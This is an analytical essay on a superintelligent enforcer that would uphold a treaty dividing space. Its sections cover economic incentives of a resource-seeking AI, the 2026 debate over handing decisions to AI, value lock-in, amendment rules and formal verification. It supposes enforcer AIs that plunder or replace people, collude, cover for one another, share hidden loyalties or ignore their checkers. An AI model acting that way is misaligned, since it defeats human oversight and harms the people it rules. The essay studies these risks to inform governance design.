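An AI that cared nothing for people might still have a selfish reason to treat them well. The economist Mancur Olson (not the Olson whose formula describes messages between galaxies) compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything, because another bandit would take whatever was left. A bandit who settles and rules a territory does better by taking only part of what people produce and protecting the rest, so that there is more to take next year. One of Olson's examples was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord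 of the 1920s, whose subjects preferred him to the roving bandits he fought.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI does better by trading. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to whichever AI takes less. If it has no rivals, it still has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output, because it will take a share of everything they produce. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave it, and that the AI is short-sighted.

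A supreme enforcer would meet two of these conditions by design. Nobody could punish it, and people could not escape if every probe carried a copy. That leaves its patience. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and the AI can either take everything once, after which production stops, or take 30 units every year. If it values a unit next year at a fraction d of a unit now, the yearly takings are worth

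30/(1 − d).

This is more than 100 whenever d is above 0.7. An AI that planned for billions of years would easily pass that threshold, so it would leave people most of what they produced.

The argument fails if the AI doesn't need people's labour. MacAskill expects that superintelligent labour could quickly become more than 99% of the economy, leaving people to produce less than 1%. People would also be using land, energy and metal. If machines could produce far more with those resources, an AI that cared only about output would gain more by replacing people than by taxing them. A patient AI would be more likely to do this, because it would be more willing to spend resources now on building the machines.

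Thompson offers another protection in case the AI has no long-term stake in humanity. People could threaten to produce only what they need to survive unless the AI pays in advance for more. That threat also depends on the AI wanting something only people can provide. A human dictator who controlled the enforcer would need taxpayers and soldiers as little as the AI would, though he might still want company or admiration.

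The argument also assumes that the AI wants to accumulate resources. An AI that wanted only to enforce the treaty would have no reason to plunder people or to help them prosper. It might prefer a poor and stagnant population, which would be easier to police.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to a superintelligence. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue, much as advocates of self-driving cars do, that once AI prevents disasters more reliably than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

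The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in February that AI should take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He has also said there will be "many cases where we do want to stay ...", even if people make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

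Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei thought no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposed letting AI govern but thought it was often desirable to let AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Castro reports that Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found Amodei's answer consistent with his other public statements.

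Amodei's distinction works for cars and drugs but is hard to apply to an enforcer. Stopping an illegal launch is a task that many lives might depend on, so by his February remark it looks like something to turn over to AI. But an AI strong enough to stop launches by any country would also be strong enough to rule, and accepting it for the sake of peace could be the trade of self-determination for security that he rejected in November.

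Others doubt that the companies' leaders are offering people a real choice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that the industry has quietly accepted that AI will take over much of governing. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball wants people to reject that view. He published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not OpenAI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied that any such consensus exists. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects to the whole enterprise in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026): "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance."

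Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable alternative to a handover. The only plan he knows of that avoids one and isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. He considers a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Trustworthy systems would stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world, a job much like an enforcer's. Mowshowitz says that the proposal would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Signatories to a division treaty would need a similar limit, because they could not finish inspecting an enforcer if a more powerful AI appeared every few months.

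## How enforcement could make the first division permanent

Even if nobody captured the enforcer and it did exactly what its makers intended, it could do lasting harm by holding everyone to a bad agreement. Human treaties seldom last long enough to do that, because governments fall, the people who signed die, and powers that dislike the terms eventually ignore them. A superintelligent enforcer might keep a treaty in force despite all of these.

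Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *What is Lock-In* gives a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that builds on Bostrom's singleton. Under this definition, an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. A supreme enforcer with fixed rules would meet that definition, at least for whatever its rules cover.

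### How an AI could keep a goal unchanged

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The founders train an AI that understands the goal, and store it as a file. People forget or reinterpret what their predecessors meant, but error-correcting codes can keep a file identical for as long as someone maintains the storage.
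2. They keep copies in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all. As the working AIs learn and change, a copy of the original checks whether they still follow the goal.
3. Loyal AIs replace soldiers, police and officials, who might otherwise rebel, take bribes, or die and leave their posts to people with other ideas.
4. The institution becomes so strong that no outside power can overthrow it.

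William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) supports this argument. It compares restarting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely in much the same way, if each could verify that every military and police AI in both countries obeyed it.

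Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attach conditions to their conclusion. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, and developers would need to know how to give an AI the goal they intended. Something from outside, such as a stronger alien civilisation, could still end the institution. They describe what would be possible and do not predict that anyone will do it.

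If the goal was wrong to begin with, exact copying preserves the mistake. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that every known intelligence consists of something like billions of adjustable weights and only probably does what anyone wants. A perfect copy of such a system would have the same rare failures.

Comparing copies can catch an error in one of them, but not an error they all share. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given century, and the majority decides. If the failures are independent, the majority has about a 0.03% chance of going wrong. If the failures come from a bug all three share, the chance stays at 1%, and adding more copies won't lower it. Forethought lists a shared bug among the main drawbacks of its scheme for probes.

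The original AI might also be a poor inspector. After a thousand years the working AIs would know far more than it did, and could justify their behaviour with arguments it couldn't follow. If someone taught it the new science first, it would no longer be exactly the original.

### How long such a regime could last

If a regime has the same chance h of ending in every year, its chance of surviving t years is

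(1 − h)^t.

If 0.5% of such regimes ended each year, half would be gone in about 139 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly rate h would have to be about 7 in 10 million, roughly 7,000 times lower.

| Yearly chance of ending | Time until half are gone | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | Practically zero |
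| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | 990,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 99% |

Ordinary agreements between rivals do much worse than any of these. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's agreement between the United States and China would start in 2029. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the scenario's team gives it around a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening before 2040. At that rate, about 6% a year, the agreement would have a 0.2% chance of lasting a century.

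But the yearly risk could fall over time. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use the time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose they have a 5% chance of losing power in each of these periods. In the first decade, that is a risk of about 0.5% a year. But the first 17 periods cover 1.3 million years, and the rulers have a 42% chance of surviving them all. If they also halve the risk from each period to the next, their chance of lasting for ever is about 90%.

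MacAskill argues that the effects of what people do now could last, because the main causes of upheaval in history could end. Rulers might stop dying, inventors might run out of major technologies to discover, and conquest might become impossible. This is his reply to the common objection that history has always been in flux, so the effects of anything people do now will eventually disappear. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be.

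This is a good answer for dangers that rulers can foresee. Unforeseen dangers are harder to rule out, and over such long periods even tiny risks matter. A yearly risk of one in a million would end 63% of regimes within a million years. Rulers also couldn't learn from experience that their regime was safe enough. After 1,000 years without a failure, they could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk was below about 0.3%.

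However, a division of space might become permanent long before a million years had passed, because the enforcer would only have to protect the owners until they could protect themselves.

### What would outlast the enforcer

A division treaty could fix the shares, the rules inside each share, and the enforcer, and each of these could last for a very different length of time.

| What the treaty fixes | What keeps it fixed | What could change it |
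|---|---|---|
| The shares | The enforcer at first, and later perhaps each owner's defences | Sales, gifts, or a redistribution that the enforcer is still able to carry out |
| The rules inside each share | A copy of the enforcer in each colony | An amendment that reaches the copies |
| The enforcer | Its strength, and the difficulty of agreeing to retire it | A consensus to retire it, a built-in end date, or defeat |

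Suppose the enforcer protects everyone's shares for 10,000 years and then switches itself off. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, owners who have spent that long building defences can keep what they have. MacAskill points out that even if they later trade or give away star systems, the starting allocation will heavily influence who ends up with what. People who had no share would gain nothing from the shutdown, and owners would be freed from any rules about how they treat the inhabitants of their star systems.

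Neyman hopes a night watchman would avoid this kind of lock-in by leaving the allocation of space to people who are wiser and more secure. An enforcer of a division treaty would lack this advantage, since its purpose is to uphold an allocation people have already made.

### What ignorant signatories can give away

In June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the lands outside Christian rule along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Columbus believed he had reached Asia, and neither country had a map of the Americas. The eastern part of South America turned out to be on Portugal's side, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

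Nobody enforced the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, so Portuguese settlers pushed far beyond the line, and in 1750 Spain and Portugal agreed on a border that mostly followed actual occupation. England, France and the Netherlands had never accepted the division, and they founded their own colonies. A superintelligent AI enforcing the original terms would have kept the Portuguese near the coast and the English, French and Dutch out of the Americas. It would not have protected the people who already lived there, because they were not parties to the treaty.

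Neyman's imaginary bargain of 1700 shows how much more a signatory could lose. England gives up its parts of Canada and receives the Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody at the time could have estimated what the galaxy was worth, and astronomers did not establish that it was one of many until the 1920s. The other powers would probably have thought they were gaining land and giving up nothing.

Signatories could have made an equally bad deal much more recently. Suppose two powers had divided the observable galaxies in 1990, with the first taking the nearest 5% and the second taking the rest. The second power would have seemed to get 19 times as much. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of space is accelerating. This acceleration puts more than 95% of those galaxies permanently out of reach, so the first power would have owned every galaxy that anyone could ever visit.

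Signatories could try to avoid such mistakes by asking superintelligent advisers before agreeing to anything. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario, a team member says that using AI to solve the philosophical problems is basically the right move, but concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Better advice would address Neyman's complaint that the powers of 1700 did not know what they were giving up, but not his complaint that they had no right to speak for later generations.

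### Permanent shares for the rich

The epilogue to Plan A drew objections because people who were rich before AGI could end up with most of space. One critic argues that this inequality would affect people's lifespans as well as their luxuries. Usable energy limits how long a mind can keep running, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic accepts that even the poorer person would live an extremely long time, but doesn't think that justifies making the difference permanent.

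The critic also worries that people who expect to keep permanently whatever they own when AGI arrives will have a strong reason to take reckless bets now and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance similarly warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine the shares will spend the critical years competing for advantage.

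How much the rich could buy depends on the price. A reader of the announcement doubts they could buy so much, because if everyone received an equal share, there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. There are about 20 billion reachable galaxies and 8 billion people, so each person would get two and a half. Buyers who spent 1% of the world's roughly $500 trillion in assets could afford 1% of the galaxies at $25,000 each, or all of them at $250 each. People who needed money, or who saw no use for a galaxy they would never visit, might well accept $250.

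A later government might normally reverse such a sale as grossly unfair, but an enforcer built to uphold every title would block the reversal. The critic would therefore ban the sale of shares, along with thousand-year leases and other ways around the ban. Laws against selling organs are a precedent, as is the US rule that people can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The AI Futures Project's supplement suggests only a waiting period before people may sell, and describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. A complete ban would stop the rich from buying everything, but it would also make the original shares more permanent, because no owner could sell or give a galaxy to someone the treaty had left out.

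*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise that today's property rights would survive superintelligence, and treats human extinction as a much less strange outcome than people trading AI shares for galaxies. A commenter replies that property might survive if AI follows its written specification in the spirit its developers intended. A division treaty would need that kind of AI to enforce it. If the enforcer worked, it would preserve the property titles because its makers had told it to, but if it failed, people would probably have much worse problems than how the shares were distributed.

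### Permanent shares for dictators

Another critic of Plan A fears that a deal with China could give a dictator unlimited power over as many as 10⁵² future people. The enforcer would protect the dictator's share from outside interference, and no revolution or foreign army would ever end the regime. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. They also have little reason to reconsider their views, because nobody can force them to answer opposing arguments.

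China might not accept a much smaller share. Mowshowitz discusses a prediction that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but not an agreement that enshrined American superiority. He thinks Washington could not agree to equality without getting a lot in return. He would be content to trade away half the reachable universe, but recognises that others might not.

Defenders of Plan A point out that its epilogue bans slavery and torture everywhere, and that the enforcer could also guarantee people the right to leave. In the discussion of the announcement, one reader objects that such bans are poorly defined and nowhere near sufficient. Even apart from that, the reader argues, giving large parts of space to fanatics would lose a great deal of value that people could otherwise have created there.

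A defender replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win. Europeans once fought wars over religion, and agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most other arrangements. The defender would also be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few hundred or a couple of thousand years.

The other side answers that AI could stop them from changing. Once a believer can tell an AI assistant "keep me faithful", someone will, and others will copy them to prove their own devotion. The defender expects this to affect only a small part of space and suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up.

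That rule, like the right to leave, works best for people whose ruler hasn't shaped their minds. MacAskill expects that a dictator with AGI could design subjects who sincerely support the regime and so would never rebel or ask to leave. To protect such people, the enforcer would have to control which minds a ruler may create. It would need that power from the start, because once a galaxy was full of these subjects, nobody inside it would object.

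### Opening space in stages

The supplement's option of releasing space in stages would limit the damage from a bad first decision. If people allocate a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on, a mistake in the first round affects only that first tenth. The loss from waiting is small at first, since a century's delay puts only a few hundred galaxies out of reach.

But the intervals could not keep growing tenfold, because the last tenth would then open after 10 billion years, when about 80% of the galaxies now within reach will have become unreachable. A proposal by the critic of permanent inequality has a similar limit. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, and decide later about each further shell 1,000 light-years thick. With more than 16 million shells, deciding on one a century would take more than a billion years, and by then it would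 be too late to send anything to the outermost. At one a year, people would finish in under 17 million years and lose well under 1% of the total.

Winners of the first round might also win the later ones. They could use their resources to become richer, or make copies of themselves if the shares depended on population. The critic suggests treating all copies of a person as one person. Someone would then have to decide when two copies had lived apart long enough to become different people, and that decision could affect who receives many galaxies.

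Allocating space in stages also requires an enforcer that can keep everyone out of the unallocated part. If people handed out all the shares at once, they could retire the enforcer once the owners could defend themselves, but reserving nine tenths for future generations would mean keeping the enforcer in power until the last round.

### The amendment dilemma

The signatories could instead make the rules easy to change. But according to Forethought, if the enforcer's code is too easy to update, rogue actors may alter it for their own purposes, and if it is too hard, it may close off moral and social progress.

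Suppose five parties vote on amendments and act independently. Each has a 10% chance of having fallen under the control of someone who wants to abuse the enforcer. Each also has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a change that is needed. If three votes are enough, an abusive change passes whenever at least three parties are captured, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

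The same method gives the other figures.

| Votes required | Chance that an abusive change passes | Chance that a needed change fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 6% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 26% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

Unanimity looks far too strict for a single vote, but less so over a long period, because the parties can vote again on a needed change that fails. If their decisions were independent each time, the chance that unanimity still blocked the change after five votes would be only 14%. An abusive change, however, might be final, because whoever passed it could abolish all further votes. Over 100 separate attempts, abusers would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once under the three-vote rule, compared with 0.1% under unanimity. The main exception is an urgent change, such as a ban on a newly discovered weapon, when there may be no time for a second vote.

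In practice the parties would probably not act independently. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, one intruder who took control of it could deliver all five votes, so requiring unanimity would give hardly any protection.

The five parties with votes would also tend to refuse the same changes, because they would be the first owners of space or their heirs. All five would lose by agreeing to give shares to countries that had been left out, or to kinds of minds that did not exist when the treaty was signed. They would have the same reason to refuse at every later vote.

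Neyman compares rules that name particular countries to an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. Pope Alexander VI drew the first line between Spanish and Portuguese claims in 1493. If the two crowns had written an amendment rule the following year, they might well have given a vote to the pope, but almost certainly not to anyone in the Americas.

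## Ways to limit or divide the enforcer's power

Amendment rules determine who can change the enforcer, but they leave all its power in one machine. Other designs would restrict that machine with a mathematical proof, split it into parts, switch it off after a time, or do without it.

### A narrow remit backed by proof

The simplest design is to keep one supreme enforcer and prove that it will never act outside its rules. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without a strong guarantee of this kind, so the case for the scheme depends heavily on what people can prove about an AI.

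Formal verification became much faster in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

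In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. Passing such a test shows only that the inputs tried were harmless. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, though it could not prove this for some others. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proofs, because a separate program checks every step.

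Google DeepMind has done something similar for the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole software library.

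A proof about an enforcer's conduct would be a much larger undertaking.

| | Proofs about the 123 libraries | A proof about the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The program finishes without crashing | No probe leaves without a genuine copy, and the enforcer does nothing outside its remit |
| Subject of the proof | Compiled programs made of exact instructions | Probably a trained network with billions of adjustable weights |
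| Surroundings | A mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux | Factories, people and rival AIs across a whole star system |
| Inputs | Anything under 64 megabytes | Anything its sensors might record in billions of years |

People have proved how some neural networks will behave, but mostly small ones with simple inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks of 300 neurons, built to help aircraft avoid collisions, and proved that dozens of them would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a certain range of distances and speeds. They could state that rule mathematically because the networks' inputs were distances, angles and speeds. An enforcer would receive images and messages, and nobody has a formula for which images show a probe.

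In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects to calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties someone has proved. A proof also relies on definitions, a model of the machine and a proof checker, and a mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless. A well-known compiler and a well-known operating system core both had bugs even after experts verified them. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that AI-written proofs are excellent for finding bugs, but they think the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

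Suppose the signatories are 95% sure that the written rules capture what they meant, and 95% sure that the model of the world behind the proof is accurate. If these are independent, even a flawless proof gives them only about 90% confidence in the enforcer. Every copy would rely on the same definitions, so a mistake in them would affect every copy. 90% confidence is far short of Forethought's target for each copy, which is a chance of failure far below one in 10²².

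The signatories could verify a small lock instead of the AI itself. Each launcher would contain a simple program that released power only after receiving the digital signature of a genuine copy of the AI. Engineers could probably verify such a program with methods close to today's. They could put similar locks on the enforcer's own machines, which would then accept only a few commands, such as cutting a launcher's power. These locks would not stop colonists from building a launcher without a lock, or stop the enforcer from persuading somebody to build new machines for it.

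A proof that the enforcer will follow its rules would leave it as strong as before, so the world would still have a singleton. If the rules contained a mistake, the enforcer would carry it out without fail.

### Dividing the enforcer

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman also considers splitting the job between several systems. One reader thinks some division is essential because of "emergent misalignment", which researchers found in 2025 when AI models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The reader infers that no AI would have only the values of a good watchman, and that signatories could not trust a single system to be politically neutral.

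**Separate systems could handle separate threats.** One might guard against biological weapons, another might block unsafe AI, and a third might negotiate between countries to prevent war. But the system that blocks unsafe AI must be able to defeat any dangerous AI, and the other enforcers are powerful AIs too. If it may shut them down whenever it judges them unsafe, it has final power over them, but if its rules exempt them, it cannot protect people from one that goes wrong.

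Enforcement systems with separate jobs could easily deadlock. The system that blocks unsafe AI might try to destroy a data centre when the system that prevents war predicts that the attack would start a war. A tribunal could settle the dispute if both systems obeyed it. Otherwise, the stronger system would win. Separate jobs would do little to prevent collusion, since the systems could agree not to interfere with each other. Having different developers build them, and running tests that tempt one system to cover for another, might make collusion less likely. If the systems acted together and nobody could resist them, they would be a singleton despite their separate jobs.

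**The enforcer could have separate parts for deciding, checking and acting.** Neyman compares this to the three branches of the US government. Suppose the deciding part proposes something outside the enforcer's remit once in every 1,000 decisions, and the checking part misses one in 1,000 of these proposals. If the errors are independent, only one decision in a million leads to a forbidden act. But if the checking part also wrongly rejects one in 100 proposals to stop an illegal launch, 1% of illegal launches get through.

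Any deadlock would help whoever was launching, so the signatories could let the acting part cut a launcher's power at once and have the checker review the decision afterwards. They could require approval in advance for any action the acting part could not undo.

The acting part would control all the machines, so it might ignore the other two. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no right to imprison Samuel Worcester, a missionary living on Cherokee land. Georgia kept him in prison for months anyway, and the Court had no force of its own to free him. If the machines needed codes from all three parts to run, the checker could stop them by withholding its code. Even then, developers who built all three parts from the same AI model might give them the same hidden loyalty, and the parts would then all supply their codes for any action that served it. The arrangement would still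 be a singleton, because its parts would form a single agency, as the branches of a government do.

**An American and a Chinese system.** Neyman suggests that if the United States and China cannot build a system they both trust, each could build its own. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American system might oversee the rest of the world. Each government would then trust the system that checks its main rival for violations.

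Neyman leaves open who would settle disagreements. The American system might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan, and the Chinese system might try to stop the American one from intervening. If neither was stronger, they would reach a standoff that could escalate faster than any government could follow. A judge without the power to enforce its decisions could help only if at least one of the systems would accept an unfavorable ruling.

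The two systems could also collude. India and Brazil would have no system of their own, so the United States and China might agree to overlook each other's violations, to the detriment of every other country. The systems might even make a bargain that served neither government. Limiting contact between them would make collusion harder, but they would need to communicate to avoid mistaking a military exercise for an attack. There would be no singleton as long as each system could resist the other, but a permanent alliance between them would create one.

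**Separate territories.** Another reader prefers that watchmen have completely separate jurisdictions and that people be free to move between them. Some watchmen might let powerful AI develop or probes escape into space, and the reader welcomes this laxity as a protection against worldwide tyranny.

For a division treaty, however, a single escaped probe is a breach. If ten territories each had a 90% chance of remaining strict, the chance that all ten did would be only 35%. The watchmen would rarely need to agree about life inside their borders, but nobody would have authority over a dispute between two territories. Free movement would discourage watchmen from oppressing people, unless they agreed to send back anyone who left. Free movement would be much less useful between galaxies, where the nearest large alternative might take two million years to reach.

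Under this arrangement, no watchman would be a singleton on Earth as long as none could defeat the others. If a distant colony had only one watchman, that watchman would still be a singleton there.

### One design or many

Forethought suggests a different kind of variety, with enforcers of very different designs that all enforce the same policy. A bug in one design would then leave the others working. But the more designs there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a fatal flaw.

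Suppose each design has a 1% chance of such a flaw, and that every colony whose enforcer has the flaw is lost. If all the colonies use one design, there is a 1% chance of losing them all together. If they are split equally between 100 designs whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one design is flawed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

On average, though, only one design in 100 fails, so the average loss is 1% of the colonies whether they all share one design or use 100. With 100 designs, there is almost no chance of losing every colony, as long as failures don't spread. This would be a reason to use many designs to protect against local disasters, such as a dictator taking over a colony.

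If one failed colony can destroy all the others, for example by triggering vacuum decay, using 100 designs raises the chance of losing everything from 1% to 63%. Most dangers probably lie somewhere in between. If a flawed design has a probability s of causing a disaster that destroys everyone, the chance that n designs lead to such a disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.01s)ⁿ.

This exceeds the 1% risk from a single design when s is greater than roughly 1/n.

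| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed | Value of s above which variety increases the risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | Not applicable |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

If Damon Binder's 25% estimate for deliberate vacuum decay is right, and every colony that escaped its enforcer would eventually cause it, using 100 designs would carry about a 16% chance of losing everything, compared with about 1% for one design. If physics makes vacuum decay impossible and nothing else can spread in the same way, using many designs is safer than using one.

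The signatories could also put the same three AIs, each with a different design, aboard every probe and require two of them to agree. Unlike identical copies, AIs with different designs might not share a bug. This would work only if no single AI could overpower the other two.

Independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and found that different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Enforcers designed by the same AI might have even more flaws in common. All of Forethought's designs would also enforce the same policy, so variety would offer no protection if the policy was wrong. Each enforcer would remain supreme in its own colony, whoever designed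 it.

### Interim charters

A time limit might prevent a bad first arrangement from becoming permanent. Forethought would prefer the first multinational AGI project to have an explicitly interim charter, because people could design a better one later, with more thought and help from advanced AI. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends requiring major new institutions to get fresh authorisation after a fixed period.

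Both cite Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate definitive ones later. The promise helped persuade other countries to accept terms that favoured the United States. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, the year negotiations on the definitive agreements began. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973.

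| | Interim agreements | Definitive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, through an agreed procedure |

The United States gave up its majority although it had most of the technology. It had practical reasons to compromise, because it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it wanted goodwill in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Whoever controlled a supreme enforcer might not need anyone's cooperation or goodwill by the time a review was due.

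A review might also come too late. Nine years passed between Intelsat's interim and definitive agreements. Over a similar period, uneven AI-driven growth could leave one signatory several times as rich as the other. The poorer signatory would then negotiate from a much weaker position, unless the enforcer guaranteed its original share of power.

The signatories would also have to decide what happens if they cannot agree on new rules. Intelsat's interim agreements remained in force until the definitive ones replaced them. If the enforcer likewise kept applying the old rules, a signatory that preferred them could benefit by stalling. If the enforcer shut down instead, a signatory that expected to win a race could refuse to renew it.

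An interim charter can lead to a much longer-lasting arrangement. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* continued the satellite system "on a definitive basis". Competition changed Intelsat more than any clause in its charter did. It lost business to domestic satellites, then to regional ones and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. An enforcer whose job included suppressing rivals would never face such competition.

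An enforcer with an end date would be a singleton until that date. Ancient Rome shows how a time limit can fail. For about three centuries the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and the dictators stepped down. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and later resigned, but Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally. Signatories who wanted an enforcer to retire on time would need to build the end date into every copy and make sure no one could extend it alone.

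### Switching off when galaxies lose contact

Enforcers could switch off only once the galaxies were physically out of contact, rather than on a fixed date, as Forethought would prefer. A disaster in one galaxy could then not spread to the rest.

Forethought argues that most people who ever live might be born after this separation, in many isolated regions. If so, only a small share of all lives would be lived under surveillance. Forethought gives no date for the separation, but the timescales support its argument. Ord estimates that the separation will happen in about 150 billion years, and astronomers expect the last ordinary stars to burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, so the enforcer would operate for about 0.15% of that time. The share of lives under surveillance could be much larger if people used up most of their energy early.

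Gravity would still hold each group of galaxies together, so people in the Milky Way would never be out of reach of a disaster in Andromeda. If the enforcers were switched off, a disaster could affect only one group, but star systems within that group could still destroy each other. The enforcer would have to stay on to prevent that, unless people had found out that nobody can cause such a disaster.

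Forethought also concedes that separation would not prevent suffering. A civilisation that nobody outside could reach would be free to torture its own inhabitants as soon as its enforcer shut down. Until then, each copy of the enforcer would hold the same supreme power over its region as one with no end date.

### Doing without a common enforcer

One reader of Neyman's essay asks why countries would need a superintelligence to commit themselves, since they could already agree to launch nuclear weapons at anyone who breaks a particular rule. The reader suspects they don't because they don't know what they want to commit to.

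Under mutual deterrence, no power is supreme, so there is no singleton. Deterrence can work only if each power would notice preparations for a forbidden launch in time and could retaliate after an attack. The rulers being threatened must also care about what would be lost at home. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on mutual deterrence between governments.

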